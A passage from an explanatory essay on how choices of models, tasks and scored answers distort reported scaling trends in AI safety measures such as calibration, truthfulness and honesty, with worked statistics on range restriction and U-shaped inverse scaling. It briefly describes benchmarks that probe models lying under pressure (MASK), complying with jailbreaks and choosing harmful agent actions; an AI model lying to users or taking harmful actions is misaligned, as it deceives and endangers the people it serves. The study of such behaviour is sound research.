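# How the choice of models and tasks distorts scaling trends in AI safety properties

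## What a scaling trend in a safety property is and where selection enters

A scaling trend is how a measured property of AI models changes as the models become larger, take more computation to train, or score higher on general tests of ability. The most familiar trend is that larger language models (programs that produce text one fragment, or token, at a time) answer more questions correctly. Researchers also look for trends in safety properties, such as whether larger models judge their own confidence better, lie less under pressure, or write out reasoning that better reflects how they reached an answer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that if a safety property improves along with general ability, researchers may do better to work on problems that scaling will not solve.

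Such trends have not always lasted. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that making an image classifier deeper and wider increased the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, then compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. In the newer families, the gap was only slightly larger for larger networks, and on images unlike the training images it was smaller for larger networks. Both findings can be right, because they describe different networks and different images. Any reported trend describes, first of all, the models and questions that researchers selected.

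### Size, compute, family and capability

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; an "8B" model has eight billion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted as floating-point operations (FLOP). When a developer does not publish this figure, researchers commonly estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Both quantities span several orders of magnitude, so plots usually show their logarithms.

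A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with a similar recipe. Comparisons within a family hold much of the data and method fixed, unlike comparisons across developers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares sizes within the Qwen 3 (8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion) and Mistral (three sizes) families. Endorsement of limits on human rights principles did not change systematically with size in any of them.

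Size is hard to use for frontier models because developers mostly don't disclose parameter counts. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release date instead. The other common substitute is a capability score, a single number that summarises a model's results on general benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Ren and colleagues built theirs from twelve benchmarks. They rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varies most across models, and took each model's value on it as its score. For 26 chat models, from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters, this combination captured 70.8% of the variance in results, and the scores ran from −7.56 to 4.85. Every score depends on which models are included, because a different set would change the benchmarks' averages and spread.

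### Strength, steepness and sign

To draw a scaling trend, researchers plot one point per model, with size, compute or capability on the horizontal axis and the safety measure on the vertical axis. They then summarise the points with a correlation or a fitted slope. The correlation r is the covariance, which measures how much the two variables vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It has no units, runs from −1 to 1, and shows how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation, which Ren and colleagues report, applies the same formula to ranks, so it also captures a consistent rise that curves. The slope b of the fitted line is the change in the safety measure per unit of scale, and b = r × (s_y / s_x), where s_y and s_x are the standard deviations of the safety measure and of scale.

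Suppose five models with training compute of 10²¹, 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP score 40, 70, 45, 80 and 65 out of 100 on a safety test. The slope is 6 points per tenfold increase in compute and the correlation is 0.56. If five other models with the same compute levels scored 50, 50.5, 51, 51.5 and 52, the correlation would be perfect but the slope would be only half a point. Their scores would rise steadily with compute, but very little. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games used to measure power-seeking, where the correlation with capability was −49.9% although scores differed little from model to model.

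The sign gives only the direction, and it depends on how the researcher codes the measure. For example, calibration error falls when calibration improves. Ren and colleagues recoded their measures so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

Leaving models out affects strength, steepness and sign differently, as two cuts to the first five models show.

| Models kept | Correlation | Slope per tenfold compute |
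|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.56 | +6.0 |
| The middle three by compute | 0.28 | +5.0 |
| Those that scored 50 or more | −0.14 | −0.7 |

Keeping only the middle three is an example of range restriction, where the sample has a narrower spread on some variable than the population of interest. Age, for example, predicts reading level well across a primary school but poorly within one class, where the children are all about the same age. With only the middle three, the correlation halves while the slope barely changes. A standard formula gives the expected drop in the correlation.

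Keeping only the models that scored 50 or more is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases by the property under study or by something it affects. For example, a study of the harm of smoking that interviewed only people over ninety would miss the smokers who had already died from it. In the table, this selection reverses the sign of the trend. With many models scattered evenly around a rising line, it would flatten the slope without reversing it, but with a handful of models it can easily reverse it. Selection on a third quantity that both scale and the safety property influence can reverse the sign in a sample of any size, an effect statisticians call collider bias.

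The mark of 50 is a performance threshold, a score that a model, task or answer must reach, or fall short of, to be included. For example, if a marathon sets one qualifying time for all ages, slow older runners don't qualify, so age appears to slow runners less among the starters than in the general population. A threshold on capability restricts the range of capability in the sample, while one on the safety measure itself selects on the outcome.

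### Calibration, truthfulness and honesty

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, in Guo and colleagues' illustration, 80 should be correct. The confidence may be the probability that the model assigns to its answer or a number that it states in words, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers:

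ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence. For example, a model might give three answers with confidence 0.9, two of them correct, and two answers with confidence 0.6, one of them correct. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are |0.667 − 0.9| = 0.233 and |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.1. Weighted by 3/5 and 2/5, they add up to an ECE of 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18.

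The result depends on the choice of bins. A model can also push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the same five answers, it is 0.27.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a typical scaling trend in calibration. In every family tested, accuracy rose with size and expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Yet the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both question sets. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a confidence level that hardly changed. On questions hard enough to keep accuracy low at every size, the same high confidence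 would leave a large error at every size, so the choice of questions largely determines whether the trend appears.

A model is truthful when what it says matches the facts, and honest when what it says matches what it appears to believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lying using facts such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that believes the rate was 4% and says so is honest but untruthful. A model that answers 11.4% to a neutral question and then writes "below 5%" in a press statement for a client is dishonest. To establish what a model believes, the researchers ask it the question three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the replies conflict, they record the model as having no belief on the matter. They don't count those cases or evasive replies as lies.

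### Where a study loses models, tasks and answers

A team that wants to know whether calibration improves with scale applies an inclusion rule, stated or unstated, at each stage in the table to decide what goes on to the next.

| Selection point | What decides | Left in the imaginary study |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Developers' plans and budgets | 200 models |
| Models released | Developers' choice of versions to publish | 90 |
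| Models accessible | Whether outsiders can obtain token probabilities | 50 |
| Models able to follow the answer format | At least 80% of replies readable by software | 42 |
| Models kept | A result on every benchmark | 30 |
| Tasks written | The risks that the authors thought of | 3,000 questions |
| Tasks filtered | Two existing models must answer wrongly | 1,000 |
| Tasks kept | Reviewers agree on the right answer | 800 |
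| Answers scored | Software finds both an answer and a confidence | 22,000 of 24,000 |

Developers choose which models to release, and outsiders rarely see the rest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a small group of providers could test several private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and submit only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

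Limited access excludes more models, and these tend to be the strongest. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main *Safetywashing* analysis, in part because log probabilities were hard to obtain from them. The one closed model they did score for capability, GPT-4o, scored clearly above all the open ones, so the main analysis missed the top of the capability range. The imaginary team could not fill such a gap from developers' own reports either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases and found that none included calibration.

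The answer format can exclude a model for reasons that have little to do with its calibration. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked small models to state their confidence as a number, and averaged results only where software could read a number in at least 80% of replies. Under one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B fell below 80% on all five benchmarks, and on one of them only 0.2% of its replies were readable. Under three other wordings, it met the threshold in 12 of the 15 combinations of wording and benchmark.

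The last step in selecting models is to drop those with too few benchmark results. Zhu began with 548 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had results on enough benchmarks, 103 of those had results on all three sparsely tested economic benchmarks, and 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed this coverage rule before looking at any score, so it could not have been tuned to the result. The 96 configurations may still differ from the other 452, and Zhu limits the conclusions to the 96.

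Benchmark authors also select tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks defined in advance. Authors may then filter tasks by how models perform on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses adversarial filtering, keeping grammar items that fooled a panel of existing models. To check for bias, the paper rescores each model family on items chosen without using that family's models. OpenAI's scores changed by −0.014 and Google's by +0.022, too little to matter, but the paper still advises caution about the scores of panel models and related models.

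The last source of selection is unreadable answers, which are not a random sample. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that software failed to read 18.8% of correct trials and 10.1% of incorrect ones, so discarding them removed right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), counting unreadable answers as wrong raised ECE by 0.029 to 0.039 on average in African languages and by 0.051 to 0.056 in English, depending on the confidence assigned to them. In the five-answer example above, losing the one wrong answer with confidence 0.9 would cut the ECE from 0.18 to 0.10. If small models lose more such answers than large ones, discarding them makes small models look better calibrated than they are and weakens or hides an improvement with scale.

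### When a trend is an artifact

A trend is an artifact of selection if it would vanish or change sign under another defensible inclusion rule. A rule is defensible if a researcher could justify it without knowing the result and it doesn't change the question. For example, requiring 70% or 90% of replies to be readable, instead of 80%, is defensible. Dropping every model under 10 billion parameters may not be, since it turns a question about models in general into one about large models.

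The idea of defensible alternatives comes from multiverse analysis, which *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes as testing a set of defensible combinations of analytic choices to see how robust an effect is. Those choices can change the results substantially. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran one published analysis in 3,072 reasonable versions. Six versions matched the original on all four outcomes, and about a third produced at least one trend in the opposite direction.

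A choice that shifts every model's score by the same amount leaves the slope of a scaling trend unchanged, but one that takes ten points only from the small models steepens a rising trend. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, draw this distinction for comparisons of speech models, which they scored on how well the models' internal representations reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, when the effect under study was 0.0545. Changing the number of vowels from five to twenty-eight moved the gap by 0.005.

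A correlation with model size that changes sign between benchmarks does not prove an artifact either, because chance alone can produce both signs when there are few models. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured how much accuracy varied when they changed the prompt, using ten models of 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters, and correlated that variation with model size. The correlation ranged from −0.244 to 0.474 across five benchmarks, and they could not distinguish it from zero on any of them. These results therefore do not establish a trend that selection could have created.

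## How a narrow range of models weakens a correlation

The correlation between scale and safety scores depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from scale and how much comes from everything else. Choosing models of similar scale reduces only the variation that comes from scale, so the correlation falls even if the effect of scale is unchanged. This is why keeping only the middle three of the previous section's five imaginary models halved the correlation but barely changed the slope.

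### The formula

Suppose safety scores rise by 5 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and individual models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the base-10 logarithm of compute has a standard deviation of 1 across the sample, the trend contributes a variance of 5² × 1² = 25 and the scatter contributes another 25. Compute accounts for half the variance, so the correlation is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. If the standard deviation of log compute is only 0.3, the trend contributes 5² × 0.3² = 2.25 and the scatter still contributes 25. The correlation drops to √(2.25 / 27.25) ≈ 0.29, even though a tenfold increase in compute still raises scores by 5 points.

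For the general case, rescale both variables so that each has a standard deviation of 1 in the full sample. The slope then equals the correlation r, the trend contributes a variance of r², and the scatter contributes 1 − r². Let u be the standard deviation of scale among the selected models divided by its standard deviation in the full sample. Selection reduces the trend's contribution to u²r² and leaves the scatter alone, so the new correlation r' satisfies

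r'² = u²r² / (1 − r² + u²r²)

and therefore

r' = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The formula can also correct a correlation, working back from the narrow sample to the full one, if r' replaces r and 1/u replaces u. For the middle three of the five imaginary models, u is 0.63 and the formula gives 0.39, while the actual figure was 0.28. The formula describes large samples, and with three points chance can easily produce a difference of that size.

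Narrowing the range of models does not change the slope, because choosing models by size does not change how safe models of a given size are. A 7B model gets the same score whether or not anyone also tests a 70B one. The estimate of the slope does become less certain, with a standard error of σ / (s_x √(n − 1)), where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter, s_x is the standard deviation of scale, and n is the number of models. With the same number of models, cutting u to 0.3 makes the standard error 3.3 times as large.

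All this assumes that the trend is a straight line, that models scatter equally around it at every scale, and that models were selected only by scale. If the trend curves, a narrow sample gives the slope of only part of the curve. If the scatter varies with scale, the correlation changes. In the example above, the narrow sample's correlation would be 0.51 if its models scattered by 2.5 points instead of 5, and 0.15 if they scattered by 10.

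Tests that are too easy also break the assumptions, by compressing the scores on the vertical axis. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would comply with forbidden requests wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. With one jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused everything and tied for the top score. After adjustment for capability, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.50 with scores on AgentHarm, which measures whether models carry out harmful tasks. When the researchers averaged scores over three jailbreaks, no model got the top score and the correlation was 0.72.

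### Direct and indirect restriction

Restriction is direct when researchers choose models by the variable on the horizontal axis, and indirect when they choose by something related to it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 chat models with between 494 million and 10.3 billion parameters. They included no larger models because their computers could not train them. That limit restricts size directly but capability only indirectly, because capability also depends on data and training methods.

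Limiting models by size can narrow the range of their sizes more than the range of their capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, a cap of 10.3 billion parameters would keep 12 of the 26 chat models. It would reduce the spread of their sizes, on a logarithmic scale, to about 55% of the original, but the spread of their capability scores only to 81%. A smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. Ren and colleagues list a capability score of 1.10 for Llama-3 8B and 0.76 for Qwen-1.5 72B.

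Psychologists who study hiring have worked out how much spread each kind of selection removes. According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, an employer who hires the top half of applicants on a test leaves 60% of the original spread in test scores. If the employer hires the top half on something else, such as an interview, and interview results correlate at 0.5 with the test, 92% of the spread remains. Even at a correlation of 0.9, 69% remains. In symbols, if z is the variable that decides selection and x is the one under study,

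u_x = √(1 − r_zx² (1 − u_z²))

A small loss of spread does not guarantee a small effect on the correlation, however. Suppose capability and safety have a correlation of 0.5 among all models, and researchers test only the most popular tenth. Popularity correlates at 0.5 with capability and at 0.6 with safety. The selected models keep 89% of the spread in capability, so the formula for direct restriction gives a correlation of 0.46. The correct formula for this case also takes account of the link between popularity and safety (y):

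r' = (r_xy − k r_zx r_zy) / √((1 − k r_zx²)(1 − k r_zy²)), with k = 1 − u_z²

Selecting the top tenth makes u_z 0.41 and lowers the correlation to 0.34. The slope also falls, from 0.50 to 0.32 in units of the original standard deviations. Selecting on scale itself doesn't bias the slope, but selecting on a related variable can if that variable has its own connection with safety.

### *Safetywashing* and the 40% line

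The best-known study of how safety benchmarks relate to capability, by Ren and colleagues, used a wide range of models. Its 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the least capable, to Mixtral 8x22B, the most capable. For each safety benchmark, the researchers computed the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and the capability scores described in the previous section. They also correlated safety scores with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate, and repeated the capability analysis on 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

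The researchers used two comparisons to judge what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of the study's own capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. The researchers called anything below 40% low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and compute. They added that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

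TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, was one of the benchmarks with a high correlation. Scores on the multiple-choice version had a correlation of 81.2% with capability and 83.1% with compute, and Ren and colleagues concluded that the benchmark measured nearly the same thing as accuracy. When models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged them, the correlation with capability fell to 32.8% for truthfulness alone and 72.9% for a score that also required answers to be informative.

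Now suppose that a team had tested only the seven most capable of the 26 models, from Qwen-1.5 110B upwards. Their capability scores run from 2.46 to 4.85, and u is 0.31. Rounding it to 0.3,

r' = (0.3 × 0.812) / √(1 − 0.812² + 0.3² × 0.812²) = 0.244 / 0.632 = 0.39

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA would fall just below the 40% line, and the team would report it as nearly independent of capability, even though neither the benchmark nor the models had changed.

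Other benchmarks would also cross the threshold. The table applies the formula to five of the correlations that Ren and colleagues reported for chat models. QuALITY consists of questions about long passages, RuLES Basic tests whether models keep to simple rules, and Discrim-Eval tests whether they treat demographic groups differently.

| Benchmark | u = 0.3 | u = 0.5 | As reported (u = 1) | u = 2 |
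|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| RuLES Basic | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Only QuALITY keeps a correlation above 0.40 with 30% of the original spread, while all five benchmarks exceed it with twice the spread. RuLES Basic is so close to 0.40 that losing a tenth of the spread would reclassify it as low. A fixed cutoff for a "low" correlation therefore means little unless the range of models is reported with it.

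These figures are approximate because the formula applies to Pearson's correlation, and Ren and colleagues reported Spearman's. Seven models always have ranks from 1 to 7, however close their scores are, so the spread of their ranks doesn't measure the spread of their scores. For TruthfulQA, the difference is probably small. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.812 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.825, and the formula gives 0.40 instead of 0.39. Ranks can still be preferable because benchmarks saturate, which makes the relationships between their scores curve. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* uses ranks for this reason.

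### Why very small models inflate a correlation

The same arithmetic works in reverse. If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.40 with capability and a researcher adds enough very weak and very strong models to double the spread, the formula gives

r' = (2 × 0.40) / √(1 − 0.16 + 4 × 0.16) = 0.80 / 1.22 = 0.66

Very small models are the cheapest way to widen a sample, and a few of them go a long way. Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so one extreme model counts for many ordinary ones. In *Safetywashing*, Qwen-1.5 0.5B has a capability score of −7.56. That one model supplies a quarter of the total squared spread among the 26. Without the four models that have fewer than 5 billion parameters, u would be 0.74, and the formula would put the TruthfulQA correlation at 0.72 instead of 0.81. (Ranks limit the pull of a single extreme model, so the effect on a Spearman correlation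 could be smaller.)

Including small models can also produce a correlation when there is no trend among the models of interest. For example, a sample might contain ten weak models and ten strong ones. Within each group, capability and safety are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The strong group averages 4 points higher on both. Pooling the groups gives a correlation of about 0.8, which comes entirely from the gap between them. The pooled data violate the assumption of a single straight line, and applying the range restriction formula would not reveal this.

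Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, raises the same problem for models from different periods. Among his 39 models from 2019 to 2025, the early ones score low on every benchmark and the late ones score high, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks. Within shorter periods, the correlations across four benchmarks averaged 0.90 for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 for four models released from September 2024 onward. So correlations within a period can be strong, and groups of eight and four models are too small to establish a decline.

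Whether the wide or the narrow correlation is more useful depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether safety has improved along with a thousandfold increase in compute needs the wide sample. A company choosing between this year's leading models should use the narrow correlation, because a figure of 0.8 that depends on including a 0.5B model would mislead it.

### Results from newer models

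No one appears to have repeated the *Safetywashing* analysis on newer models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 56 capability and safety benchmarks run on 53 models from 31 families. It tested whether benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing rank models in the same order, rather than correlating each safety benchmark with one capability score. Safety benchmarks often ranked them differently. A narrow range of models is unlikely to explain this, since the open models alone ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters.

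One of their results does match *Safetywashing*. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. *Safetywashing* had reported a correlation of 76.8% between capability and scores on the BBQ questions that contain enough information to be answered.

Range does not explain every unstable correlation. Wang and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. Across the first nine models, the share of safe records correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. Range restriction cannot account for this drop, because adding eleven models to nine cannot reduce the standard deviation of MMLU scores below 65% of its original value, and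 by the formula that would still leave a correlation of 0.72. Either the other eleven models must have followed a different pattern, or the first nine correlated so strongly by chance.

Results from samples of this size could well be due to chance. The same study found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models and include a range of performance levels. Even with the fifteen models it uses, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero.

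For some weak correlations, the formula can show how narrow the range of models would have to be to hide a stronger one. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how prone models are to choose harmful actions when working as agents. It found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). For a correlation of 0.40 to shrink to 0.10, u would have to be about 0.23. So unless the models tested covered less than a quarter of the capability range of interest, the correlation over the wider range is also weak by Ren and colleagues' standard.

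The choice of capability measure matters too, because a test on which most models score about the same restricts the range of capability however varied the models are. *Smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models' honesty scores on MASK with three capability benchmarks. The correlation was 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.47 with LiveBench and 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1. The sets of models overlapped but were not identical, and the 95% intervals were wide (−0.21 to 0.50 for Humanity's Last Exam), so the differences may be due to chance.

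### The dispute over corrections

If a narrow sample weakens a correlation by a known amount, correcting for it seems natural. Psychologists have made this correction in hiring studies for decades, but they have recently come to disagree about it.

An employer that wants to know how well a test predicts job performance among all applicants can observe performance only among the people it hired. The statistician Karl Pearson published a correction for this problem in 1903. Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook *Personnel Selection* set out separate corrections for direct and indirect selection. It also gave a wartime example in which the US Army Air Forces admitted about a thousand men to pilot training regardless of their test scores. The combined test score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training among all of these men, but only 0.18 among the 136 who would have met the usual standard.

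Correcting for range restriction requires the spread of scores among all applicants, which most studies do not report. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, therefore took the ratio of restricted to full spread from the few studies that reported it and applied it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues argue that this led to overcorrection for decades. The studies that reported a ratio had tested applicants, and the employer had often used the test to decide whom to hire, so restriction was direct and large. Most of the others had tested existing employees hired on some other basis, so restriction was indirect and, in Sackett and colleagues' view, usually small.

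Sackett and colleagues give the example of a European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests. It covered 120 studies, about 78% of which had tested existing employees, but it had the ratio of employees' spread of scores to applicants' for only 20. Correcting all the studies by the average ratio raised the estimated correlation with job performance from 0.40 to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues removed the correction, which returned the estimate to 0.40. They were equally sceptical of the most widely cited correlation for cognitive ability, 0.51, which was calculated by assuming that employees had 67% of the spread of applicants. In a later set of 264 comparable studies, employees had 94% of the spread.

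Their revised estimate for cognitive ability is 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same set questions, had the highest correlation at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40. Most methods that had ranked high before still did, but their correlations were typically 0.10 to 0.20 lower. When a study gives no trustworthy ratio, the authors recommend making no correction, because they consider a slight underestimate better than a large overestimate.

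*Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article by SIOP, the field's professional society, described the work as a challenge to 50 years of research. But Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the case against correcting studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues' follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarises the reactions to that point and recommends how to make such corrections in practice. A critic of both papers called the reassessment of cognitive ability premature and objected that it neither corrected for range restriction nor allowed for job complexity.

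The size of the correction should depend a lot on how people in the old studies got their jobs. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above 0.50 between different selection methods, and at that level an employer who hires on one method removes little of the spread in another. Their case for small corrections is strong as far as spread is concerned, but a selection method that itself predicts the outcome can lower a correlation considerably while removing little spread, as the example of popular models showed. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to determine how large a correction should be.

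Researchers who study AI models can usually obtain capability scores for models outside their sample, so they can calculate u instead of borrowing it from another study. But they have no equivalent of the pool of applicants, so they have to decide which models the correction should refer to, and the corrected correlation depends on that choice. A correlation of 0.39 among the seven strongest *Safetywashing* models becomes 0.81 when corrected to the spread of all 26, and 0.71 when corrected to the spread of the 22 with at least 5 billion parameters.

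The direct formula is also wrong for most convenience samples. Researchers tend to pick models that are popular, open or cheap to run, and any of these traits may be related to safety independently of capability. A hardware limit like Ahrabian and colleagues' is closer to the case the formula assumes, if size is on the horizontal axis.

Even when the formula fits, correction does not make a small sample more informative. For seven models with a correlation of 0.39, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.88. Correcting both ends with u = 0.3 widens it to −0.89 to 0.99, which covers almost every possible correlation. A researcher would learn far more by testing a few more models from the missing part of the range.

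## How the sizes and families pooled can reverse a trend

A narrow range of models weakens a correlation but doesn't reverse a linear trend. The observed trend can reverse if the true relation is curved, because the sizes sampled then determine which part of the curve researchers see. It can also reverse if the sample pools model families that differ in more than size.

### When the relation is curved

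Suppose five models with 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters score 50, 35, 30, 35 and 50 on a safety test. The score falls up to 10 billion parameters and then recovers.

| Models tested | Correlation | Slope per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 10 billion | −0.96 | −10 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 10 billion to 1 trillion | +0.96 | +10 |

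A team would report that scaling makes models much less safe if it tested the three smallest models, but would have equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion if it tested the three largest.

If the curve is y = a(x − c)² + d, where x is the logarithm of size and c is the turning point, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced values of x has the slope 2a(m − c), where m is the middle of the range. In the example, a is 5 and c is 10 (the base-10 logarithm of 10 billion), so the sign of the trend depends only on whether the middle of the range is below or above the turning point.

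### TruthfulQA

The best-known reversal of this kind concerns truthfulness. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested four model families on questions about common misconceptions and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

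Lin and colleagues had expected this. A language model learns to predict human text, and people often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck. A larger model learns such patterns better, so it repeats more popular falsehoods. To check that the questions weren't simply worded in a way that confused large models, the researchers changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. On these altered questions, truthfulness rose with size in every family. (They had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, a filter that a later section examines.)

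The small models scored better partly because irrelevant or non-committal answers counted as truthful, and larger models gave more informative answers. Yet larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, where a model cannot avoid answering. There, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one, and no model did significantly better than random guessing. So although the small models had yet to learn the misconceptions, they were not truthful in any useful sense.

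By 2024 the trend had reversed. Among the chat models in *Safetywashing*, scores on the multiple-choice version rose strongly with both capability and training compute. A turning point at some number of parameters cannot explain the change, because GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters and the largest of the later models had 180 billion. Training probably contributed at least as much as size, since the later models had different training data and had gone through chat training, which GPT-3 had not. Lin and colleagues had doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would help much, and expected more from fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and better prompts.

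### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven of the more than eighty submissions won awards. The organisers judged entries partly on how strongly performance fell as models grew, so the winners are not typical tasks. They tested the winning tasks on several model families, with models of up to 280 billion parameters.

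In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then ran the eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM model, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly five times as much as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but it fell and then recovered on six and rose throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One of the eleven tasks, for example, asks the model to continue a regular sequence of symbols but break the pattern at the end. A small model can neither continue the pattern nor follow the instruction, so it scores about as well as chance. A medium-sized model learns to continue the pattern, so it is wrong more often than the small one. A large model can follow the instruction to break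 the pattern. This would also account for the results on TruthfulQA, with the popular misconception as the distractor. Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA among earlier examples of U-shaped scaling. They did not test the explanation experimentally.

The evidence for the recovery is weak on some tasks. Four sizes of PaLM were tested, so the upturn can depend on the largest model alone. Wei and colleagues note that this model often did no better than the smallest one. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, who ran the contest, report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that larger PaLM models still scored below small ones on three of the U-shaped tasks. A straight line fitted to all four sizes could still slope downwards on such tasks, even though performance had begun to improve.

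The prompt can also change the shape of a scaling trend. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the trend became U-shaped on three of the four tasks that had still shown a decline, and flat on the fourth. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM scored nearly 100% at every size on a logical deduction task where the trend had been U-shaped.

Curves can also bend the other way. On a contest task about prompt injection, in which a model has to ignore instructions hidden in the text it is processing, McKenzie and colleagues found that performance first improved with size and then declined. A study limited to small models would have found this task reassuring. (Researchers have also reported a V-shaped curve for the faithfulness of models' written reasoning, which a later section discusses.)

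### A claimed transition in truthfulness

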